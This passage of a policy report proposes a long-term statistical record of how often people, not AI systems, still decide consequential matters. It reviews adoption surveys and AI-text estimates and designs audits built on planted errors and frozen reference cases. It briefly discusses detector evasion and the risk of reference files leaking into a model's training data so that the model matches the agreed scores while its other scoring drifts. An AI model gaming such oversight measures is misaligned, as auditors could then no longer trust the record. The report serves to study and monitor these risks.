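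Other surveys of firms report very different levels of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. About nine in ten of these executives reported no effect on employment or productivity, much like the Census respondents. Part of the gap in reported use may come from some surveys including more large firms, which are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the Census data to show that 18 percent of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32 percent of the employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census series with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals instead of businesses and so provides a partly independent check on the trend.

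Since 2023, Gallup has asked American employees how often they use AI at work. The share who use it at least a few times a year rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, when 8 percent used it daily. The question is simple enough to repeat for decades, but someone who uses AI a few times a year has hardly changed how they work.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, gives more detail about what people delegate to AI. Models rate samples of conversations with Claude on the same set of questions, and in January Anthropic (2026) added a rating of how much autonomy users give the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the June report (Anthropic, 2026) finds that autonomy is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's tool for longer tasks, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even for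 the same kind of work. For example, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products and a single instruction in Claude Code.

This rating comes closer to measuring who decides than any business survey does. But in June Anthropic also replaced its occasional seven-day samples with continuous sampling, added a classifier and changed how it reports different products. These changes were justified, because people had moved from chatting to delegating long tasks. The same report includes a survey, linked to usage data for about 9,700 people, in which those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. About 30 percent of respondents work in computing or mathematics, against 4 percent of US workers, so the result is weak evidence about employees in general.

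Anthropic's conversations are private, so outsiders cannot reclassify them. The largest public collection, WildChat-4.8M, came from people who let researchers keep their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses about 2.5 million of these conversations, dated March 2023 to July 2025, from 1.8 million hashed internet addresses. The average of 1.4 conversations per address is too low to follow most people over time. The later data contain huge unexplained spikes, and the paper excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. An open archive is a poor baseline if the kinds of people or programs contributing to it keep changing.

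Estimates of AI-written text have an advantage over all these series, because researchers can still test old web pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, so the 35 percent figure may not hold for undated pages.

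The pages from 2021 and 2022 work like a test gas of known composition. Hardly any of them can have been AI-written, so the share the program flagged, about 1 percent, is roughly its false alarm rate. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, also tested 62,370 pages with a stronger commercial program from the same company. The two programs agreed on 96 percent of pages, but most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

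These checks cannot rule out drift, because new AI models may write in ways the program misses, and people may pick up AI habits and be flagged by mistake. The signs of AI writing also change quickly. In the study, the share of flagged pages on .com sites rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, typical AI words such as "delve" became slightly less common on recent pages, so a fixed list of words would have shown a small decline.

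The digital marketing agency Graphite estimates that AI has produced about half of new online articles for more than a year, with no further rise, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). This estimate and the 10 percent figure can both be right, because Graphite counts new articles, while the 10 percent covers everything still online. The first resembles emissions and the second a concentration, which can keep rising while emissions stay level. *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* adds that Graphite sells AI-based marketing, and that weighting pages by their readers would change the results, since people still mostly read what other people write. Kulveit and colleagues asked about widely consumed content, so the lack of weighting by readership matters a good deal.

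Two public dashboards gather such figures. One person runs *Tracking AI Influence*, which was set up specifically to follow gradual disempowerment and also lists related news. The newer Dead Internet Tracker combines estimates of AI text and bot traffic with counts of monthly Wikipedia editors and of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. The Wikipedia and Stack Overflow counts began long before ChatGPT. But people who stop asking questions on Stack Overflow may be getting better answers from a chatbot, and the count doesn't show whether they have lost influence.

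### How the series compare

The atmospheric records suggest five tests for a baseline series: whether it measures a defined quantity, began before the change, uses a stable method, has an independent check and has an open archive. The dashboards measure nothing themselves, so they can be no more reliable than the series they display.

| Series | Defined measurand | Start before AI | Stable method | Independent check | Open archive |
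|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Yes | No (2023) | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gallup employee survey | Yes | No (2023) | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Partly | No (2025) | No | No | Partly |
| Rated Claude conversations | Yes | No (2024) | Yes, for one year | No | No |
| AI text on the web | Partly | Yes (2021) | Yes, so far | Partly | Yes |
| Labour's share of income | Yes | Yes (1929) | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
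| Democracy ratings | Partly | Yes (before 1900) | Mostly | Partly | Yes |

The late start of the Census series matters less than it appears from the table, because AI use was only 3.7 percent when the series began. The late start of the rated conversations is a bigger problem. They began two years after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how often people got distorted beliefs or bad advice from sources such as search engines and friends before then.

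### Are existing statistics enough?

The two series at the bottom of the table do best on most tests, and neither was designed for AI. This supports the view that no new record is needed. If people lose influence over the economy, their pay, employment and spending should eventually fall relative to output. If they lose influence over governments, elections should become less free or matter less. Statisticians who have no stake in whether AI turns out to be dangerous already track these things in most countries, with decades of data from before AI. Tabarrok's use of the Census answers shows how quickly such data can test an alarming prediction.

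This argument is strongest for the economy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves use official figures, in which labour receives about 60 percent of US output and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A large, lasting fall in labour's share would be the clearest sign yet that the economy depended less on people.

Such a fall could take years to confirm. Suppose AI lowered labour's share by 0.2 percentage points a year, and the share otherwise varied by 1 point from year to year. The formula that gave 4.5 to 7 years for Halley's October ozone gives

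n = (3.3 × √3 × 1 / 0.2)^(2/3) ≈ 9 years

Detecting a trend in labour's share of income would take longer in practice, because recessions and booms last several years and look like short trends. The share also changed before AI, for reasons economists still dispute, so the figure alone could not establish the cause, just as low ozone readings alone could not show whether chlorine or wind was responsible.

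Kulveit and colleagues warn that measures can look healthy while human influence declines. The warning applies most where people can lose control of decisions without losing pay. For example, a bank could keep all its loan officers on full salary while they approved whatever an AI system recommended, and neither wages nor employment would change.

Democracy ratings have the same gap. The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to judge whether elections are fair and courts are independent, among other things. Its ratings for some countries go back to 1789. A parliament would probably keep its score if its members won fair elections and then voted as their AI advisers suggested.

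## Designing a long record of human influence

No existing data series tracks how often people still make important decisions, but researchers have already proposed or built many of the parts that such a record would need. The design below is this report's own proposal, except for steps that cite a source.

### What to measure

The main indicator would be the share of consequential decisions in which a person could have changed the outcome and sometimes did. Auditors would measure it every year in the same group of public bodies and firms.

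The European Union's AI Act offers a ready-made list of consequential decisions about individuals, which, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), covers employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. The list does not cover decisions that organisations make about themselves, such as closing a factory. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track major corporate decisions too, so the record would add any decision that commits more than 1 percent of an organisation's yearly budget.

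The record's definition of "could have changed" would borrow from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares a person's position in an automated decision to a gate or a switch. A gate is a person without whom the system cannot issue a decision, such as a manager who must sign every refusal. A switch is a person who can stop or alter a decision that the system would otherwise make alone. Either would count if the person can act before the outcome takes effect and has the authority, information and time to do so.

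This is not enough, because Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it is, so an official who approved everything unread would qualify. The record must also show that people sometimes did change the outcome, which no single decision can show. Auditors would therefore look at a stream, meaning all decisions of one kind in one organisation. A stream would count only if people changed at least 1 percent of the outcomes that AI proposed that year. Decisions that people make without AI would count automatically.

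The table shows the calculation for four invented streams.

| Stream | Decisions a person could have changed | AI proposals that people changed | Share that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit claims at a city council | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Loan applications at a bank | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Job applications at a retailer | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Exam appeals at a university | 100% | No AI used | 100% |

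The average is 65 percent. An indicator based only on whether a person was in a position to intervene would have given 90 percent, because the retailer's managers sign every rejection. The 1 percent threshold is arbitrary, but it has to stay the same from year to year. Auditors would also publish the underlying rates so anyone could recalculate the share with another threshold.

A narrow measurement of human influence can still be valuable, even though influence is not one physical quantity like the number of molecules in a litre of air. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. But Halley's instrument measured one quantity above one place, and that was enough to reveal the ozone hole.

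Further series could cover other kinds of influence. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that people affected by a decision, and not only officials, should be able to question and reshape it. Auditors could measure this from appeals, but the number of appeals is a poor guide because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests also checking how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether a different person re-examines the case.

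Even several series would leave gaps. A council that writes the rules for a fully automated benefits system still has a lot of influence, but the indicator would record none. It would also miss a loss of influence at a court where judges decide every case but AI chooses which cases reach them. If the series gave conflicting results, there would be no agreed way to combine them.

### Testing whether people really decide

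The share of AI proposals that people accept is hard to interpret. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Officials say they accept its scores about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Catalan prisons use another, RisCanvi, to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. An official put the acceptance rate at "95% of cases, if not more" in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also cites studies in which people often overrode recommendations.

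An acceptance rate of 95 percent could mean that the algorithm is usually right or that officials hardly think about it. In Catalonia, prison staff interview the inmates and enter the risk factors themselves, so the result partly reflects their own judgement. VioGén gives more reason to worry. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed found that the algorithm had rated 55 of them as at negligible or low risk. Police probably should have overruled it more often, though such cases are much easier to spot in hindsight.

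Auditors could distinguish the two explanations by planting cases in which the AI's recommendation is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using such cases to train staff and checking a sample of agreements with the AI for rubber-stamping. Using planted cases as a yearly measurement would be new. The auditors would make some errors obvious and others subtle, and would withdraw each case before it affected anyone.

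They would publish the share of planted errors that staff caught next to the main indicator. If people changed fewer of the AI's proposals but still caught as many planted errors, the AI had probably improved. If both figures fell, people had probably stopped checking. This comparison would partly answer Kulveit and colleagues' question of how to tell helpful AI assistance from a harmful loss of influence.

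Some decisions have no correct answer, so auditors can't plant errors in them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant, which requires no view on who deserves a place. Auditors could adapt this method by giving two similar groups of officials the same file with opposite AI recommendations. If the decisions nearly always followed the recommendation, the officials would be adding very little to them.

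The auditors would also need to read enough files. If staff change 1 percent of outcomes, a sample of 50 files has about a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no changes, and a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance. An organisation that logs every proposal and every final decision would spare its auditors most of this work.

### Choosing the organisations

Most governments do not know whether their courts or utility companies use AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Some American states publish lists of their AI systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) mentions 75 uses in Maryland's list and 31 systems in Connecticut's. Federal agencies also publish lists, but Atkinson and O'Bryan note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) that these omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security uses. Government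 auditors have found some of the federal lists incomplete or inaccurate.

These lists would be useful for checking what organisations tell the auditors. But they contain only organisations that already use AI, so a panel drawn from them would miss the change from human to automated decisions. It would be better to draw 100 public bodies and 100 firms from ordinary registers, whether or not they use AI, and follow three streams in each. With 600 streams of equal weight, no single stream could move the average by more than 0.17 points.

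A fixed panel has the same advantage as instrument A in the first section's example, because any bias in the choice of organisations stays roughly constant. But firms go bankrupt, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate those that keep people in charge. If the panel dropped these firms, the record would not include that loss. The auditors would therefore run a second panel, with a new sample of organisations each year, and compare the two.

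Another objection is that people, unlike air, change their behaviour when someone measures them. A firm that knew about the 1 percent rule could tell its staff to make trivial changes. Auditors could ignore changes that made no difference to the person affected, and planted errors are harder to cheat on because staff have to check the cases to find them. The audits themselves might still make staff more careful. The second panel would help estimate this effect by comparing organisations in their tenth year with organisations in their first, but it could not show what happens in organisations that auditors never visit.

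Keeling could sample air that had spent days over the ocean, whereas no organisation is beyond the reach of AI. But Mauna Loa was never perfectly clean either, and comparing an organisation with its own past does not require a clean site. Organisations that adopt AI late can also serve as a comparison group for a while. The comparison would be imperfect, since officials who never use AI will still read letters and applications written by it, and the group will shrink as adoption spreads.

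### Frozen reference cases

The standards of the people and AI models that score the decisions could drift. As automation becomes normal, raters might come to accept a 20-second glance at a file as a real review, and the indicator would then stay level while human influence fell.

To detect this, the organisers would prepare 1,000 anonymised case files in the first year, agree on a score for each, and never change the files. Every year they would mix these files with the new ones so that raters could not tell them apart. Any change in the scores of these original files must come from the raters. The table gives an invented example.

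| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel decisions that count, as scored | 70% | 71% |
| Frozen cases that count, as scored | 70% | 76% |
| Drift of the raters since year 1 | 0 points | +6 points |
| Panel decisions that count, corrected | 70% | 65% |

Without the frozen cases, human influence would seem to have grown slightly. With them, the record shows a loss of 5 points.

The correction is itself uncertain. Suppose the raters in year 6 reversed 100 of the 1,000 original scores, 80 in one direction and 20 in the other. The net drift would be 60 cases, or 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty of roughly √100 / 1,000, or 1 point. With 250 frozen cases and the same rate of reversals, the uncertainty would be 2 points.

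AI raters need an additional safeguard because companies withdraw old models. The organisers could use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, and store it with its exact settings. It would score a given file almost identically in 2026 and 2046, like a reference gas that never changed. But it would be worse at judging kinds of decision that did not exist when its developers trained it, so the organisers would have to replace it occasionally and run the old and new models side by side for at least a year each time.

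The frozen files must also stay secret. If they leaked into a new model's training data, the model could reproduce their agreed scores even as its scoring of other files drifted. The organisers could seal 200 of the frozen files and use them only every five years. If a model matched the agreed scores less closely on the sealed files than on the others, that would suggest a leak.

The original scores for the frozen cases could be wrong, so these cases do not provide the external reference point that many social systems lack. They can still show a trend as long as they keep the scoring standard the same. The harder problem is that new decisions will look less and less like the frozen cases. Adding new reference cases every five years while keeping the old ones would reduce this problem but not remove it.

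### The starting point and the time to detection

The record could begin before ChatGPT if auditors scored old case files from the organisations in the panel. Atkinson and O'Bryan similarly ran an AI-writing detector on more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. The detector flagged almost nothing in the documents from 2021. By 2026, it flagged an average of 5 percent of the text in the American documents and 7 percent in the Chinese ones, and the increase was statistically significant in four of the ten sources.

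Old case files may not show who really decided, and officials no longer remember. The 95 percent figure for VioGén shows how quickly such information becomes unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, and officials gave the same number in 2024, so either police behaviour had not changed in ten years or they were repeating an old result.

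The formula of Weatherhead and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long the new record would take to show a decline. It has a factor of 3.3 for monthly readings. With one reading a year, the factor is 3.3 × √12, or about 11.4. If yearly values scatter by 2 points around the trend and the true share falls by 1 point a year, then

n = (11.4 × 2 / 1)^(2/3) ≈ 8 years

Monthly readings would cut the detection time to about 3.5 years, but only if each were as precise as the yearly one, which could require twelve times as many audits. Using old records would take less work. If records from about ten earlier years established the normal level, as earlier October readings did at Halley, detection would take about 5 years.

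| True decline | Yearly readings | Yearly readings, normal level known | Monthly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 12.8 years | 8.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 point a year | 8.1 years | 5.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 points a year | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 points a year | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

The shortest times are only approximate, since two yearly readings are too few to establish a trend. All the times rest on the assumption that good and bad years do not come in runs. Changing the method halfway through, as the Census Bureau did, would lengthen the 8 years to almost 13 unless the old and new methods overlapped.

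Whether this is fast enough depends on how fast human influence changes. If it had begun falling by 1 point a year when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and auditors had started measuring it then, they would have a clear result around the end of 2030, after a fall of 8 points. New rules might take another three years to become binding, as the London phase-out of CFCs did after the Ozone Trends Panel's summary. That would bring the total loss to 11 points, which seems tolerable.

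A decline of 5 points a year would be visible in less than three years, but by then the loss would be 14 points, and it would reach 29 points before any rules took effect. In a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), institutions lost, within 15 to 20 years, the ability to recover. The simulation is weak evidence because it does not use measurements of real institutions, but the possibility of irreversible loss is a good reason not to rely on yearly readings alone.

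The yearly record should therefore confirm changes that first appear in faster indicators. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose running their detector every month on a fixed set of government sources, with selection rules announced in advance. The governments would not need to cooperate. The detector measures AI-assisted writing, which may come from press officers rather than policymakers, and people can deliberately evade it. But a sudden rise would help auditors decide where to look first.

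### Access to company data

A serious practical objection is that companies hold most of the data and have little reason to share them, but European law already forces some companies to do so. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains that the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to justify each decision to remove or restrict content and to submit the justification to a public database. The European Commission recently counted 3.8 billion justifications from 367 platforms in 180 days, with 43 percent of the decisions fully automated.

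The 43 percent is one of the closest existing figures to the proposed indicator, but it has two weaknesses. Maynard reports in *DSA statements of reasons* that Google Shopping accounts for a large majority of the justifications, nearly all of them about product listings. If one platform supplied 60 percent of the records and raised its automated share from 40 to 50 percent, the overall figure would rise by 6 points with no change on any other platform. Giving each stream equal weight avoids this problem.

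The other weakness is that platforms report their own figures, as countries do under the Montreal Protocol. Platforms must also publish separate transparency reports, which now use the same categories as the database, so anyone can look for mismatches (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*). But a company could make the same mistake in both. Auditors could check more independently by sending test applications to banks and employers and timing the answers. A refusal within seconds would show that no person had considered the application, but a slow answer would not show that a person had, because software can be programmed to wait.

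Law could also help outside the platforms. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office oblige businesses to answer its surveys. They describe voluntary reporting as more flexible, but note that the companies that volunteer the most information may not be typical. They also list data that governments could request, including how many minutes a month an AI provider's service is down. With this data and the panel, auditors could measure an organisation's dependence on AI by comparing how many decisions it made during an outage with how many it makes on a normal day.

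Stein and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring could expose users' private data and firms' commercial secrets. A statistics office is a sensible place for the archive because it already protects confidential business data. It could publish the scores without names, let approved researchers examine the files, and keep an encrypted copy abroad. These protections would not satisfy a firm that believes its decision rules are its main advantage, and the archive would not cover intelligence agencies.

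### Rules for strange readings

The discovery of the ozone hole suggests that auditors should handle anomalies by publishing how many readings they flag, keeping the raw data, sharing results before they are final, and never relying on a single reference.

Publishing the number of flagged readings matters most here, because some decisions will leave too little evidence to score. Suppose auditors cannot score 2 percent of decisions in one year and 15 percent five years later, and 70 percent of those they score count in both years. The indicator would stay at 70 percent, but if none of the unscored decisions involved a person, the true share would have fallen from 68.6 to 59.5 percent. Automated systems may well leave less evidence of who decided, so a rise in unscorable decisions might be an early sign of change. The auditors would publish the count for each sector and investigate any sharp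 rise.

Raw scores should stay in the archive even when auditors reject them, since later researchers may find that they were correct. Provisional results should be published within months and clearly labeled as provisional, so that other teams can compare them with their own. Halley's ozone readings could have helped NASA in this way if they had been published sooner.

Two teams, each with its own frozen cases, would guard against errors like the wrong readings from the South Pole. They should also use different AI models. Two teams using the same model could agree closely and both be wrong, just as an error in the Scripps standards could once have affected NOAA's carbon dioxide record.

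### Finding the cause

A fall in the indicator would not show that AI caused it. Officials may have less time because of budget cuts, or less discretion because a new law prescribes their decisions. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where influence falls | Effect of hiding AI recommendations in random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to AI | In streams that have adopted AI, after they adopt it | Decisions change noticeably |
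| Heavier workload | Wherever workload rises, with or without AI | Little change |
| Stricter rules | In all streams under the same rule, at the same time | Little change |

The experiment in the last column is feasible. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection that compared decisions by staff who could see an algorithm's score with decisions by staff who could not. Without the algorithm, staff selected Black children for investigation 20 percentage points more often than other children. Staff who saw the score produced smaller disparities than unaided staff or a rule that simply followed the algorithm. The staff's judgement therefore had a measurable and, in this case, beneficial effect.

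The same method can show that people make things worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which participants judged defendants with and without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. An indicator of human influence therefore does not measure whether decisions are good, so governments should not treat every fall in it as a failure.

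Experiments within organisations can establish AI's effect on particular decisions, but not on the whole economy, where a firm may automate because its competitors have. Comparing sectors that adopt AI at different times would help, but only until nearly all of them have adopted it.

### From measurements to obligations

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early proposal for systematic public monitoring of AI. It recommended that governments start with small pilot projects, such as tracking which economic tasks AI performs, and keep the core data in public hands. It ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. A record of human influence would need some of that information, because customers cannot see who makes a firm's decisions.

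Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, private companies would fund measurements that served commercial interests. Some of the most detailed data on AI use now come from a company, Anthropic, where Clark worked when he wrote the paper. Anthropic is free to change or end the series, though coming from a company does not make the data wrong.

*The Closing Window* (2026) calls for AI developers to report their hardware stocks, incidents and the capabilities of their systems, so that governments know when to restrain development. Such reports could give earlier warning than the panel, since AI must be able to do a job before it can take it over. But *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and a capable system doesn't affect human influence until someone uses it.

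The AI Act already requires something close to what the indicator measures. Article 14 requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign competent staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can, and that until late 2027 only private contracts will settle whether the human check is real. Regulators could test the ability directly by planting errors.

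Governments could begin with their own agencies, which they can order to take part. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that governments are more willing to set expectations for others than to accept the same scrutiny of their own AI. It calls for public registers and disclosure of decisions that involve AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* adds that each recommendation should name the law, budget or contract that will enforce it and the people who can invoke it.

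The law could require a response whenever the indicator fell by a set amount. With noise of 2 points, a 5-point fall would happen by chance in about one in 26 comparisons between single readings, and about one in 160 between two-year averages. A reasonable rule would therefore use two-year averages and require both teams to confirm the fall. The government would then have a year to propose a remedy or ask parliament to accept the change openly.

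The rule would not assume that anyone knows how much loss is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the unsolved questions, so a fall of 5 points could trigger a decision but not determine what it should be.

Linking the measurements to obligations also gives people a reason to distort them. The duty to respond should therefore fall on the government, not on the organisations in the panel, whose names would stay confidential. Regulators who wanted to punish a particular firm would have to do their own inspection. A government embarrassed by the results could still cut the auditors' budget, which is a good reason to fund at least one of the two teams from outside the country.
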